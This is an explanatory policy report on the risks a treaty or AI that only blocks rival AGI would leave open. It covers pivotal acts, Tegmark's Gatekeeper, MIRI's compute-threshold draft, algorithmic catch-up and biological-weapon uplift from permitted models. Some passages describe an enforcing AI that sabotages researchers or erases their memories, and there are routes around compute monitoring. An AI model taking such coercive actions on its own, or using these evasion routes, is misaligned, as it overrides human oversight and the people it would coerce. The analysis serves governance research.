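# Risks left open by a mandate that only blocks rival AGI

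## What a mandate that only blocks rival AGI is

A blocking mandate gives its enforcer a single task, which is to prevent rival projects from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. The idea comes from researchers who expect a badly made superintelligence to kill everyone, and who think someone will build one unless they are stopped. Some of these researchers have wanted to give the job to an advanced AI, and others want governments to do it under a treaty. Either way, pandemics, coups, wars and crime are left to whoever dealt with them before.

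People who favour such a mandate argue that AGI is the most urgent danger and that a small job is easier to do safely than a large one. They do not usually claim that the mandate would solve those other problems. Even if their argument is correct, the world could still suffer an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, from a cause the mandate does not cover. The size of this risk depends a good deal on the mandate's terms.

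### The terms of the order

Published versions differ in what they forbid, where they draw the line, who enforces it and how long it stays in force.

A mandate that only blocks rival AGI forbids anyone from building AI above a certain level. It doesn't restrict what people do with AI below that level. Some versions forbid only the end result, another superintelligence, and leave the enforcer to judge which projects are heading there. Versions written for governments also forbid intermediate steps, such as very large training runs, because inspectors need something they can see and count.

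The ceiling is the line above which the mandate blocks AI. AI below it is called sub-threshold AI and stays legal. Ideally the ceiling would be a level of capability, but nobody can measure the capability of a system that does not exist yet, so drafters tend to use a stand-in, most often the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The limit is then a total number of FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. A ceiling just short of human ability leaves far stronger tools in private hands than one at the level of an early chatbot.

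Some plans allow one advanced AI to exist and have it enforce the ban on rivals. That AI is the permitted system, and the people or institutions able to direct or alter it are its controllers. If a plan allows no advanced AI, inspectors and courts enforce the ban with military backing.

Few proposals cover in much detail how the order ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole agreement; they mostly set out how a single state may leave. For a limit on training computation, Finke separates relaxation, where the parties raise the limit in steps as conditions are met, from termination, where the agreement ends for good. The candidate conditions all have faults. If the limit expires on a fixed date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years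 preparing, which leads to a surge when it expires. If a council of experts must first declare AI development safe, governments may disagree with the council about which dangers count, since one state may care most about mass unemployment and another about AI that escapes control. If states may withdraw, the notice period must be short enough for them to stay ahead of a newcomer outside the treaty; Finke suggests four months, roughly the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, specifies the conditions for continuing, with withdrawal possible in extraordinary circumstances.

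The mandate's duration determines how long the world must get by with every other danger unaddressed. A ten-year mandate has to coexist with a decade of new weapons and political crises, and one with no end date also has to coexist with everything invented after that.

### The pivotal act

The blocking mandate comes from the idea of a "pivotal act", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In later usage, the term means a good event that changes the strategic situation so much that it secures a good outcome or makes one much more likely.

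The entry calls the definition guarded because its writers expected people to stretch it. They give the example of a grant-seeker who studies how robotic cars put truck drivers out of work. The grant-seeker argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI, so the study bears on the fate of the world. The guarded definition rules this out, since almost anything can be linked to the fate of the world through a chain that long. Curing cancer would be very good, but it does not count either, because it would not change the danger from AI.

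Among the acts that might count, Arbital lists a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. This is a blocking mandate. Whether the block is temporary matters, as a metaphor from the same entry shows. Superintelligences are the aces in a deck of cards, red for good and black for catastrophic, and cards are dealt until an ace comes up. A Joker that permanently keeps every ace out of play would be "not necessarily good, but definitely astronomically significant". A permanent blocking mandate is like that Joker because it removes the red aces along with the black. A temporary one is worth having because it gives somebody time to change the mix of the deck, so its value depends on what happens in that time.

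Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, illustrates the power needed to block every rival AGI project with a deliberately crude example, in which an AI builds self-replicating microscopic machines and uses them to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. Yudkowsky does not recommend this. The example mildly overstates what would be needed, and he chose it partly because any real candidate would be just as politically unacceptable. Melting the GPUs is cruder than a mandate because it would end lawful uses of the chips along with unlawful ones, and it would presumably work only until someone rebuilt the factories. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes with approval a passage in which Yudkowsky argues that no AI can be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop everyone else from building AGI. An AI that enforced a mandate against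 rival AGI would therefore have to be formidable, even if it were told to leave everything else alone.

Critch starts from the same premise but argues that a laboratory known to be planning such an act would frighten other laboratories into racing to get there first, and would have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders. Critch would rather spread the change over many institutions, in what the post calls a "pivotal process". It sketches an "AI immune system" in which several states and companies separately harden the internet and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to run rogue AI. In a reply beneath the post, Yudkowsky asks who would run the pulse emitters, what would happen to countries that refuse monitoring, and whether the resulting world government would stay friendly to its citizens. Critch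 seems right that an openly shared effort would cause less panic than a secret one, but Yudkowsky's questions still apply, because dividing the work among many institutions does not reduce the total monitoring and coercion it requires.

### Why keep the job small

In the "strategic background" to its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI placed the act in a longer sequence, working backwards from a good long-run future to the steps most likely to have led there (MIRI 2017). First, a careful project builds a "minimal aligned AGI" and gives it a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks. The resulting technology ends the acute risk period, the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the stable period that follows, people improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem. Humanity decides what kind of long-run future it wants only after that.

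MIRI put the steps in this order to avoid rushed decisions about the long-run future. It held that nobody can yet say with much confidence what a good one looks like, and that people who decide under time pressure would get it badly wrong and be unable to undo it. This is usually called lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. Stopping rival AGI projects removes the time pressure but may not secure the years of calm reflection the plan needs. A war or an engineered plague could end that calm as surely as a rival AGI could, and MIRI's sequence has a step for ending the danger from AGI but no separate step for these other dangers.

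MIRI argues for a minimal AGI because it thinks developers are more likely to succeed in aligning one. Aligning any AGI is very hard, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI writes in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that every capability developers have to align "adds some extra difficulty and additional points of failure". He says developers should give the system the fewest abilities that will do the job and also over-engineer it for safety. The design should still fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than its developers intended. Bensinger was correcting readers who had taken "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if MIRI were advising developers to do only a little safety work before turning the system on.

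Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why a limited system might be easier to align. It contrasts a Task AGI, which follows a series of limited human orders, with a Sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A Task AGI can ask its users what they meant, before and during the work, and needs only as much power as the task requires. Its tasks end, so it gains nothing by putting ever more effort into them. Building one requires a good description of one job, while building a Sovereign requires a description of everything that people value. The entry estimates that these advantages reduce the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

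In the discussion under the entry, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects that a system that must consult people at every significant decision will be hopelessly slow compared with one that predicts what they would say, and that the restriction adds little safety. Yudkowsky replies with better than even odds that a cautious machine that reports its large side effects for checking is much easier to build than one that has to judge long-run consequences for itself. Nobody has built either, so the disagreement still rests on intuition.

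This argument is also harder to apply to a blocking mandate because guarding the world against new AGI projects, unlike melting chips, has no end. The guard has to watch the whole planet indefinitely, and the people it watches may be trying to deceive it. A blocking mandate therefore lacks some of the advantages that Arbital claims for bounded tasks. The argument about breakable parts still applies, since a guard with orders about AGI, germs, coups and border disputes would have more to get wrong than a guard with orders about AGI alone.

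### The Gatekeeper

The purest published case of a blocking mandate is the "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence in one of the futures that the physicist Max Tegmark imagines in *Life 3.0* (2017). Its only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Its makers build in this goal so that it survives as the machine improves itself. The Gatekeeper watches for attempts to build a rival, using the least intrusive surveillance available. It responds first by spreading ideas that praise human self-rule. If researchers persist, it discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) to erase their memories of what they found.

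One of the two complaints Tegmark attributes to the Gatekeeper's critics is that it would leave technological progress "forever stymied". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book's scenarios for the Future of Life Institute, lists this as a consequence, alongside helper robots of slightly subhuman intelligence, which the Gatekeeper allows in any number. The Gatekeeper would block only the progress that requires superintelligence. Tegmark's example is the settlement of space: if that takes a superintelligence's help, humanity stays in the Solar System. People could still invent whatever is possible with their own minds and slightly subhuman robots, which may include some very dangerous things.

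The other complaint is that the Gatekeeper does not restrict what people do so long as they build no rival. In Tegmark's account it would not try to prevent them from causing great suffering or going extinct, because it is designed only to block rivals. This is less dangerous in the setting Tegmark gives it, an egalitarian utopia that has already ended poverty and has little left to fight over. In the present world, the same machine would do nothing about nuclear arsenals or dictatorships.

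In Arbital's terms, the Gatekeeper is a Sovereign with a very limited goal. Nobody gives it orders after it starts, so nobody can use it for private ends, but nobody can amend its instructions if they prove too narrow either. A Task AGI that did the same guarding would have controllers who could amend its instructions. The drawback, according to Arbital, is that its users would be tempted to misuse it for as long as they used it, whereas a Sovereign's makers are tempted mainly while they are building it.

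### Monopoly and treaty

A blocking mandate can take two forms. In a monopoly, a permitted system enforces the ban on all others. In a treaty, nobody may build a system above the ceiling, and people enforce the ban by ordinary means, including whatever AI they have below that ceiling.

The names refer to whether a permitted system exists, not to the legal form, so a treaty can create a monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. This would not be a pure blocking mandate, because the body has other work. In the version in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), it also studies how to control advanced AI and ensures that the benefits of safe systems reach the whole world. But the same body would run the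 only legal AGI project and suppress illegal ones.

Opinion among the people who started this line of thought has moved towards the treaty. MIRI (2024) reported that until recently it had placed much more hope in solving AGI proliferation with the help of aligned AI. It had since lost confidence that alignment research would succeed in time, and had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. It now works for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft text, which is the fullest statement of the treaty form. Anthony Aguirre, whom Tegmark credits with suggesting the Gatekeeper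 idea, has since argued in *Keep The Future Human* (2025) for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence altogether.

A monopoly gives its controllers a machine without equal, unless that machine is a Gatekeeper that answers to no one. A treaty creates no such machine, so nobody gains that power, but humanity also has no superhuman helper if another danger arrives. Human enforcement has its own risk. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, an extreme case, a worldwide surveillance state run by people bans advanced AI research and lasts for millennia.

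### A mandate that works perfectly

Critics of these plans mostly doubt that they would work. States might cheat, inspectors might miss a hidden data centre, or the permitted system might turn on its makers. These doubts are serious, but they can distract from the separate question of what the world would look like if the plan succeeded. The rest of this report therefore assumes that nobody builds a rival AGI or superintelligence above the ceiling for as long as the order lasts, and that the permitted system, where there is one, does what it is told.

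The remaining risk is the risk of catastrophe that persists under this assumption. It comes from the mandate's scope, since nothing has gone wrong in its execution. Some of it comes from sub-threshold AI, which can give a person uplift, meaning more ability to do harm than the same person would have without AI. Some of it has little to do with AI. The assumption also covers less than it may appear to. A permitted system that does what it is told will obey if its controllers tell it to crush an opposition party, and a mandate that covers only rival AGI does not forbid that.

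## What the ceiling removes and what it leaves in use

Even if a blocking mandate works perfectly, a catastrophe could still happen in four ways. Someone could cause one with AI below the threshold, for instance by using a model that is still legal to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid. A catastrophe may need no AI at all, like a nuclear war over a border. The people who control the permitted system could cause one by using it against others. Enforcement could also cause one, for instance if one state bombs another's data centre and the other retaliates.

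A lower ceiling weakens the tools that people may lawfully build, so they can do less harm with sub-threshold AI. It has almost no effect on the danger of a border war. In a monopoly, it also doesn't weaken those who control the permitted system, because that system is exempt. It probably makes enforcement more dangerous, because inspectors looking for smaller projects must search more buildings and question more people, which gives officials more chances to abuse their powers.

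### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, governments that join ban new training runs above a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first show officials the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Developers don't need permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

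The upper figure is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They chose a cautious number, partly to leave a buffer in case algorithms improve.

The draft also requires anyone whose cluster has more capacity than 16 H100s (data-centre chips from Nvidia) to keep it at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. By the draft's estimate, a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Its owner could train a small model without anyone noticing, but training a forbidden one would be impractical.

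Finally, governments restrict research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, better AI chips, and ways of spreading training over many small sites. Work on applications such as drug discovery or materials science stays legal, and the draft encourages it. Officials can let some applied projects exceed the 10^24 ceiling. The test is whether research advances general ability towards superintelligence, so work on a narrow system with one dangerous speciality could be allowed.

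### A fixed ceiling and better algorithms

A limit on computation does not stop capability from increasing. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of F FLOP achieves what would have taken F × g^t FLOP at the start. A 10^24 FLOP run would match an initial 10^26 FLOP run when g^t = 100, which takes t = ln 100 / ln g years.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which comes from an earlier study of training between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the hundredfold gap closes in about 4.2 years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a roughly sixfold yearly gain, which closes the gap in about 2.6 years.

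To get that figure, they placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then related each model's capability C to its training computation F by the equation C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability rises with extra computation and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6. The result depends heavily on k, and the plausible range across the three families runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

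Even sixfold may be too slow for this purpose. Under a ceiling, the relevant rate is catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to reach an old level of capability falls for later developers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, and gives an overall forecast of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the post objected that the high figures come mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computation to compensate for poor algorithms. Later models could beat those two with much less computation even if the best methods had not improved so much.

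| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Years until a 10^24 run matches an initial 10^26 run | Years until a 10^22 run does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 20× | MIRI | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The last column concerns models that anyone could train without asking permission.

The 10^26 FLOP mark is a useful comparison because recent frontier models used about that much training compute. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer backslashN adds that this total includes training after pretraining, and thinks the news is bad for any agreement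 that relies on counting computation. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Still, if governments adopted the 10^24 ceiling today and did not restrict research, developers could lawfully train models as capable as most 2026 Claude models by early 2031 at the threefold rate, or by mid-2029 at the sixfold rate.

Progress under a ceiling may be slower than this. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Developers held to 10^24 FLOP would miss part of the benefit. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether the rate of progress varies with scale, so they assume it doesn't.

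An experiment on small models also supports this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly under twofold a year. The study covers only pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, and not the later training stages that have contributed much of the recent progress.

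A ceiling on computation might also slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this link into its forecasts, so slower growth in computation also means slower algorithmic progress. The paper's model assumes there will be no runaway in which software improves itself without more hardware, so its forecasts offer less reassurance to anyone who fears one.

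Another response is to measure something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, has proposed that laboratories set common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the computation stays the same, so a limit on loss would catch gains that a FLOP limit misses. But Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more useful or dangerous model.

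### What a research ban changes

If the research ban works completely, g falls to 1 and a 10^24 run achieves no more in ten years than it does now. A leaky ban still slows progress. At 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold gap takes more than 11 years to close, and at 1.2-fold it takes about 25. Even under perfect enforcement, a mandate that only caps computation lets legal AI grow stronger, while one that also stops general algorithm research mostly keeps it at its current level.

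Without a ban on research, the enforcer would have to keep lowering the ceiling. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or right. They are not enthusiastic about banning research, but they prefer it to policing home computers.

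The computation needed can also fall suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. An approach unlike present-day deep learning might need far less computation than that, which is why the draft lets officials extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI research.

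The ban would have to cover a lot of work. In Patel and Han's experiment, most of the gain came from data, and people collect and filter text for many purposes besides training AI. The draft would give inspectors access to the data for runs above 10^22, but developers would not have to report smaller runs.

People could also ask the models already in use to do the forbidden research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much in this way. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so someone would have to reassess this. If they can do the research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as what they train, which according to the draft would probably be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

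### Models already in circulation

A ceiling on training does not remove models that already exist. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft allows people to keep running these models and data centres to keep serving chatbots such as ChatGPT to the public. If the agreement took effect today, it would also allow the continued use of the models of late 2026, unless governments added an order to withdraw them.

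The AI that people can legally use would therefore start well above the ceiling. The arithmetic about 10^24 runs gives the time until a newcomer can lawfully build a model as strong as today's, but people can already use today's models. The date of the agreement therefore matters at least as much as the ceiling it sets. Each year of delay adds that year's models to the permanent stock, and lowering the ceiling later does not remove them.

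For models that run only on a company's servers, the damage is partly reversible, because the company can refuse requests and close accounts, and a government can order it to shut the model down. Anyone may have a copy of an open-weight model, because its maker has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models, so their draft caps post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model, at 10^23 FLOP. The cap prevents large improvements but allows small ones, and on the draft's figures 16 H100s would reach it in about ten weeks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how far post-training can make a model more dangerous or more willing to assist with harmful requests. If a small amount of post-training can do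 either to a serious degree, the 10^23 FLOP cap is much too high.

Some open models are also small enough to run at home. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If that still holds, then after a halt at the end of 2026 people could still use ordinary computers to run models close to the best of late 2025, and chip inspectors would not see it.

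Falling costs let people do more with a fixed stock of models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In their example, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later a newer model did so for about 0.04 cents. If an attack needed $1 million worth of AI work today, the same work would cost less than $6,000 after two more years at that pace.

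The price of a given level of AI performance would probably fall more slowly under MIRI's draft agreement. Much of the fall comes from newer models, and the draft stops the large training runs behind many of them and restricts research on more efficient chips. But people could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and stopping them would serve the agreement's purpose only if the same methods also helped to train better models. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases its estimate of the fall on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the estimate may not hold for criminal tasks.

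### Safety as a by-product of enforcement

Supporters of a halt can fairly object that this picture is too pessimistic, because the measures used to stop AGI would also reduce other dangers. Barnett and Scher make the fullest case for this. They sort catastrophic risks into four classes: loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals; misuse, in which malicious or careless people cause catastrophes with AI; war between great powers over AI; and bad lock-in, such as a stable world dictatorship.

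They then rate four courses the world might take. In a halt, states jointly stop frontier AI. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control everyone else's AI. Light-touch regulation resembles the situation when they wrote, with companies mostly free to act as they like. In the fourth, rival states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

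| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgements by two people who favour the halt, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. If AI stops improving, terrorists will not get more powerful AI assistants. States that can inspect each other's chips have less reason to fear a secret breakthrough and strike first. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the work argues that the monitoring infrastructure would also address misuse by bad actors, and that building it through international cooperation would make war less likely and help prevent authoritarian lock-in. A blocking mandate very likely reduces these dangers compared with an unrestrained race.

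However, some blocking mandates would need different ratings. The halt that Barnett and Scher describe can cover the use of frontier models as well as their development. MIRI's later draft treaty lets existing models keep running, so its risk of misuse should be higher than the "low" in the table. The risk classes cover only AI, so they exclude pandemics and wars unrelated to it. On lock-in, the halt scores no better than light-touch regulation. Barnett and Scher say that central control of computing resources creates a major risk of authoritarian control, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

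Under a blocking mandate, inspectors have a duty to find forbidden training. Their work may also reduce other harms, such as misuse, but only as a by-product. If they also had a duty to prevent misuse, they would need the power to look for it, and people could hold them responsible for missing it.

With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. One verification method suggested in the draft by Scher and colleagues is therefore to link chips with slow cables, so that a data centre can run models but not train them. This would serve the mandate very well, but it would not stop a customer from using a permitted model to plan an attack. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to learn as little as possible about what the chips are doing, to protect military secrets and users' privacy. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms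 on the chips will one day allow fewer inspections. As these methods get better at detecting only forbidden training, they will reveal less about other crimes.

The by-product is most dependable where it comes from the freeze on capability, because a terrorist cannot use a model that nobody has built. It is much weaker where it depends on someone noticing misuse of an existing model. In discussing how the agreement might end, Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders could require progress on misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions. That would give governments a reason to work on these problems during the halt, but the draft does not make the enforcement body responsible for solving them.

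## Biological weapons made with permitted AI

An engineered epidemic is probably the worst harm a small group could cause with AI that a blocking mandate leaves legal, because a contagious germ keeps killing without further effort from the attacker. Two kinds of legal AI could help cause one. General chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer anyone's questions, so they may help novices do things they otherwise couldn't. Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They propose new sequences, which may extend the abilities of experts who already know how to use them.

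Chat models tend to become more useful to an attacker as they approach AGI, so a mandate that stops them short of AGI also limits the help they can give. But the mandate may not cover biological design tools at all, because a tool can be very good at its one job and still be no closer to AGI than a chess program is.

### The stages of an attack

A biological attack has five broad stages. Someone must intend a mass killing, choose or design an agent (the germ or toxin), acquire it, produce enough of it in a form that works, and release it. AI mostly supplies information, but several of the barriers to an attack are physical.

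| Stage | What AI might add | What AI does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little, though a plan that looks feasible may tempt more people | The motive, which very few people have |
| Design | Summaries of research, advice, new sequences from design tools | Proof that a design works, which takes experiments |
| Acquisition | Help with planning and paperwork | The material itself, from suppliers who may check their customers |
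| Production | Explanations and troubleshooting | Equipment, practised hands and time |
| Release | Help with planning | People willing to do it and able to avoid arrest |

The expected number of successful attacks is roughly N × d × a × p × r, where N is the number of serious attempts and the other letters are the chances of getting through design, acquisition, production and release, each assuming the earlier stages succeeded. None of these chances can exceed 1, so AI can add little at a stage where attackers seldom fail. Suppose half of all attempts get through design, 2% of those get through production, and the other stages rarely fail. Perfect design advice would then only double the number of successes, while advice that raised the success rate at production to 10% would multiply it by five. If most attackers fail at production, the most useful evidence is about how much AI helps people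 with laboratory work.

### Chat models and novices

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, treated chat models and design tools as separate threats. It found that studies of both were immature and often speculative or weak in method. The evidence on chat models has improved a good deal since then. Chat models now beat experts on written tests, but they helped beginners only a little in the one large laboratory trial.

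The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which covers how to carry out and troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full version, including 172 that need images, and warns that the test measures practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, scored 58%, according to Anthropic's system card (a safety report that a developer publishes with a model).

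Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge carries over to laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to pick. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

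Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but the small number of successes limited what the trial could detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

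The partial results favour AI somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just misses statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even slightly lowered the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it.

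The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and beginners could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, and the AI group's trust in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests make the models look more useful than they are because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer.

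A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The laboratory came fully equipped, the materials were in stock, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, practise more with the models and use better ones. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

The result still surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for forecasts before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 8% and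 16%, though the groups are small enough for chance to explain some of the difference. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved faster on written benchmarks than most forecasters expected.

### Stronger models and trained users

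The models in Hong's trial are well out of date. If governments froze AI at the end of 2026 and let existing models run, as MIRI's draft treaty would, attackers would have much better ones. Most of the evidence on those newer models comes from their developers.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use an existing type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

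Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the same judgement Anthropic made about Mythos 5.1. The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution, because the company says it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1. Anthropic had found CB-2 a closer call in June, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

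In the exercises behind the Mythos 5.1 judgement, biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The experts rated most of the scenarios as feasible. A group of Anthropic's science fellows, given a similar assignment, produced plans that reviewers considered only marginally feasible. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation for their beginners' poor results, and it suggests that a chat model increases the danger from a competent biologist more than the danger from an amateur.

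In one defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to devise protection for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher than teams without one, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who were asked said they could not have done it without the model. Generalists using AI might also nearly match specialists in planning an attack, although a written plan is still far from a working product.

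Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the CB-2 threshold because the model rarely had new ideas, accepted whatever framing a user supplied, and made over-optimistic plans. Better prompting and software around the model reduced some of these faults, but it still lacked new ideas. If training were halted, people could therefore still get somewhat more out of existing models, though perhaps not enough to cross CB-2.

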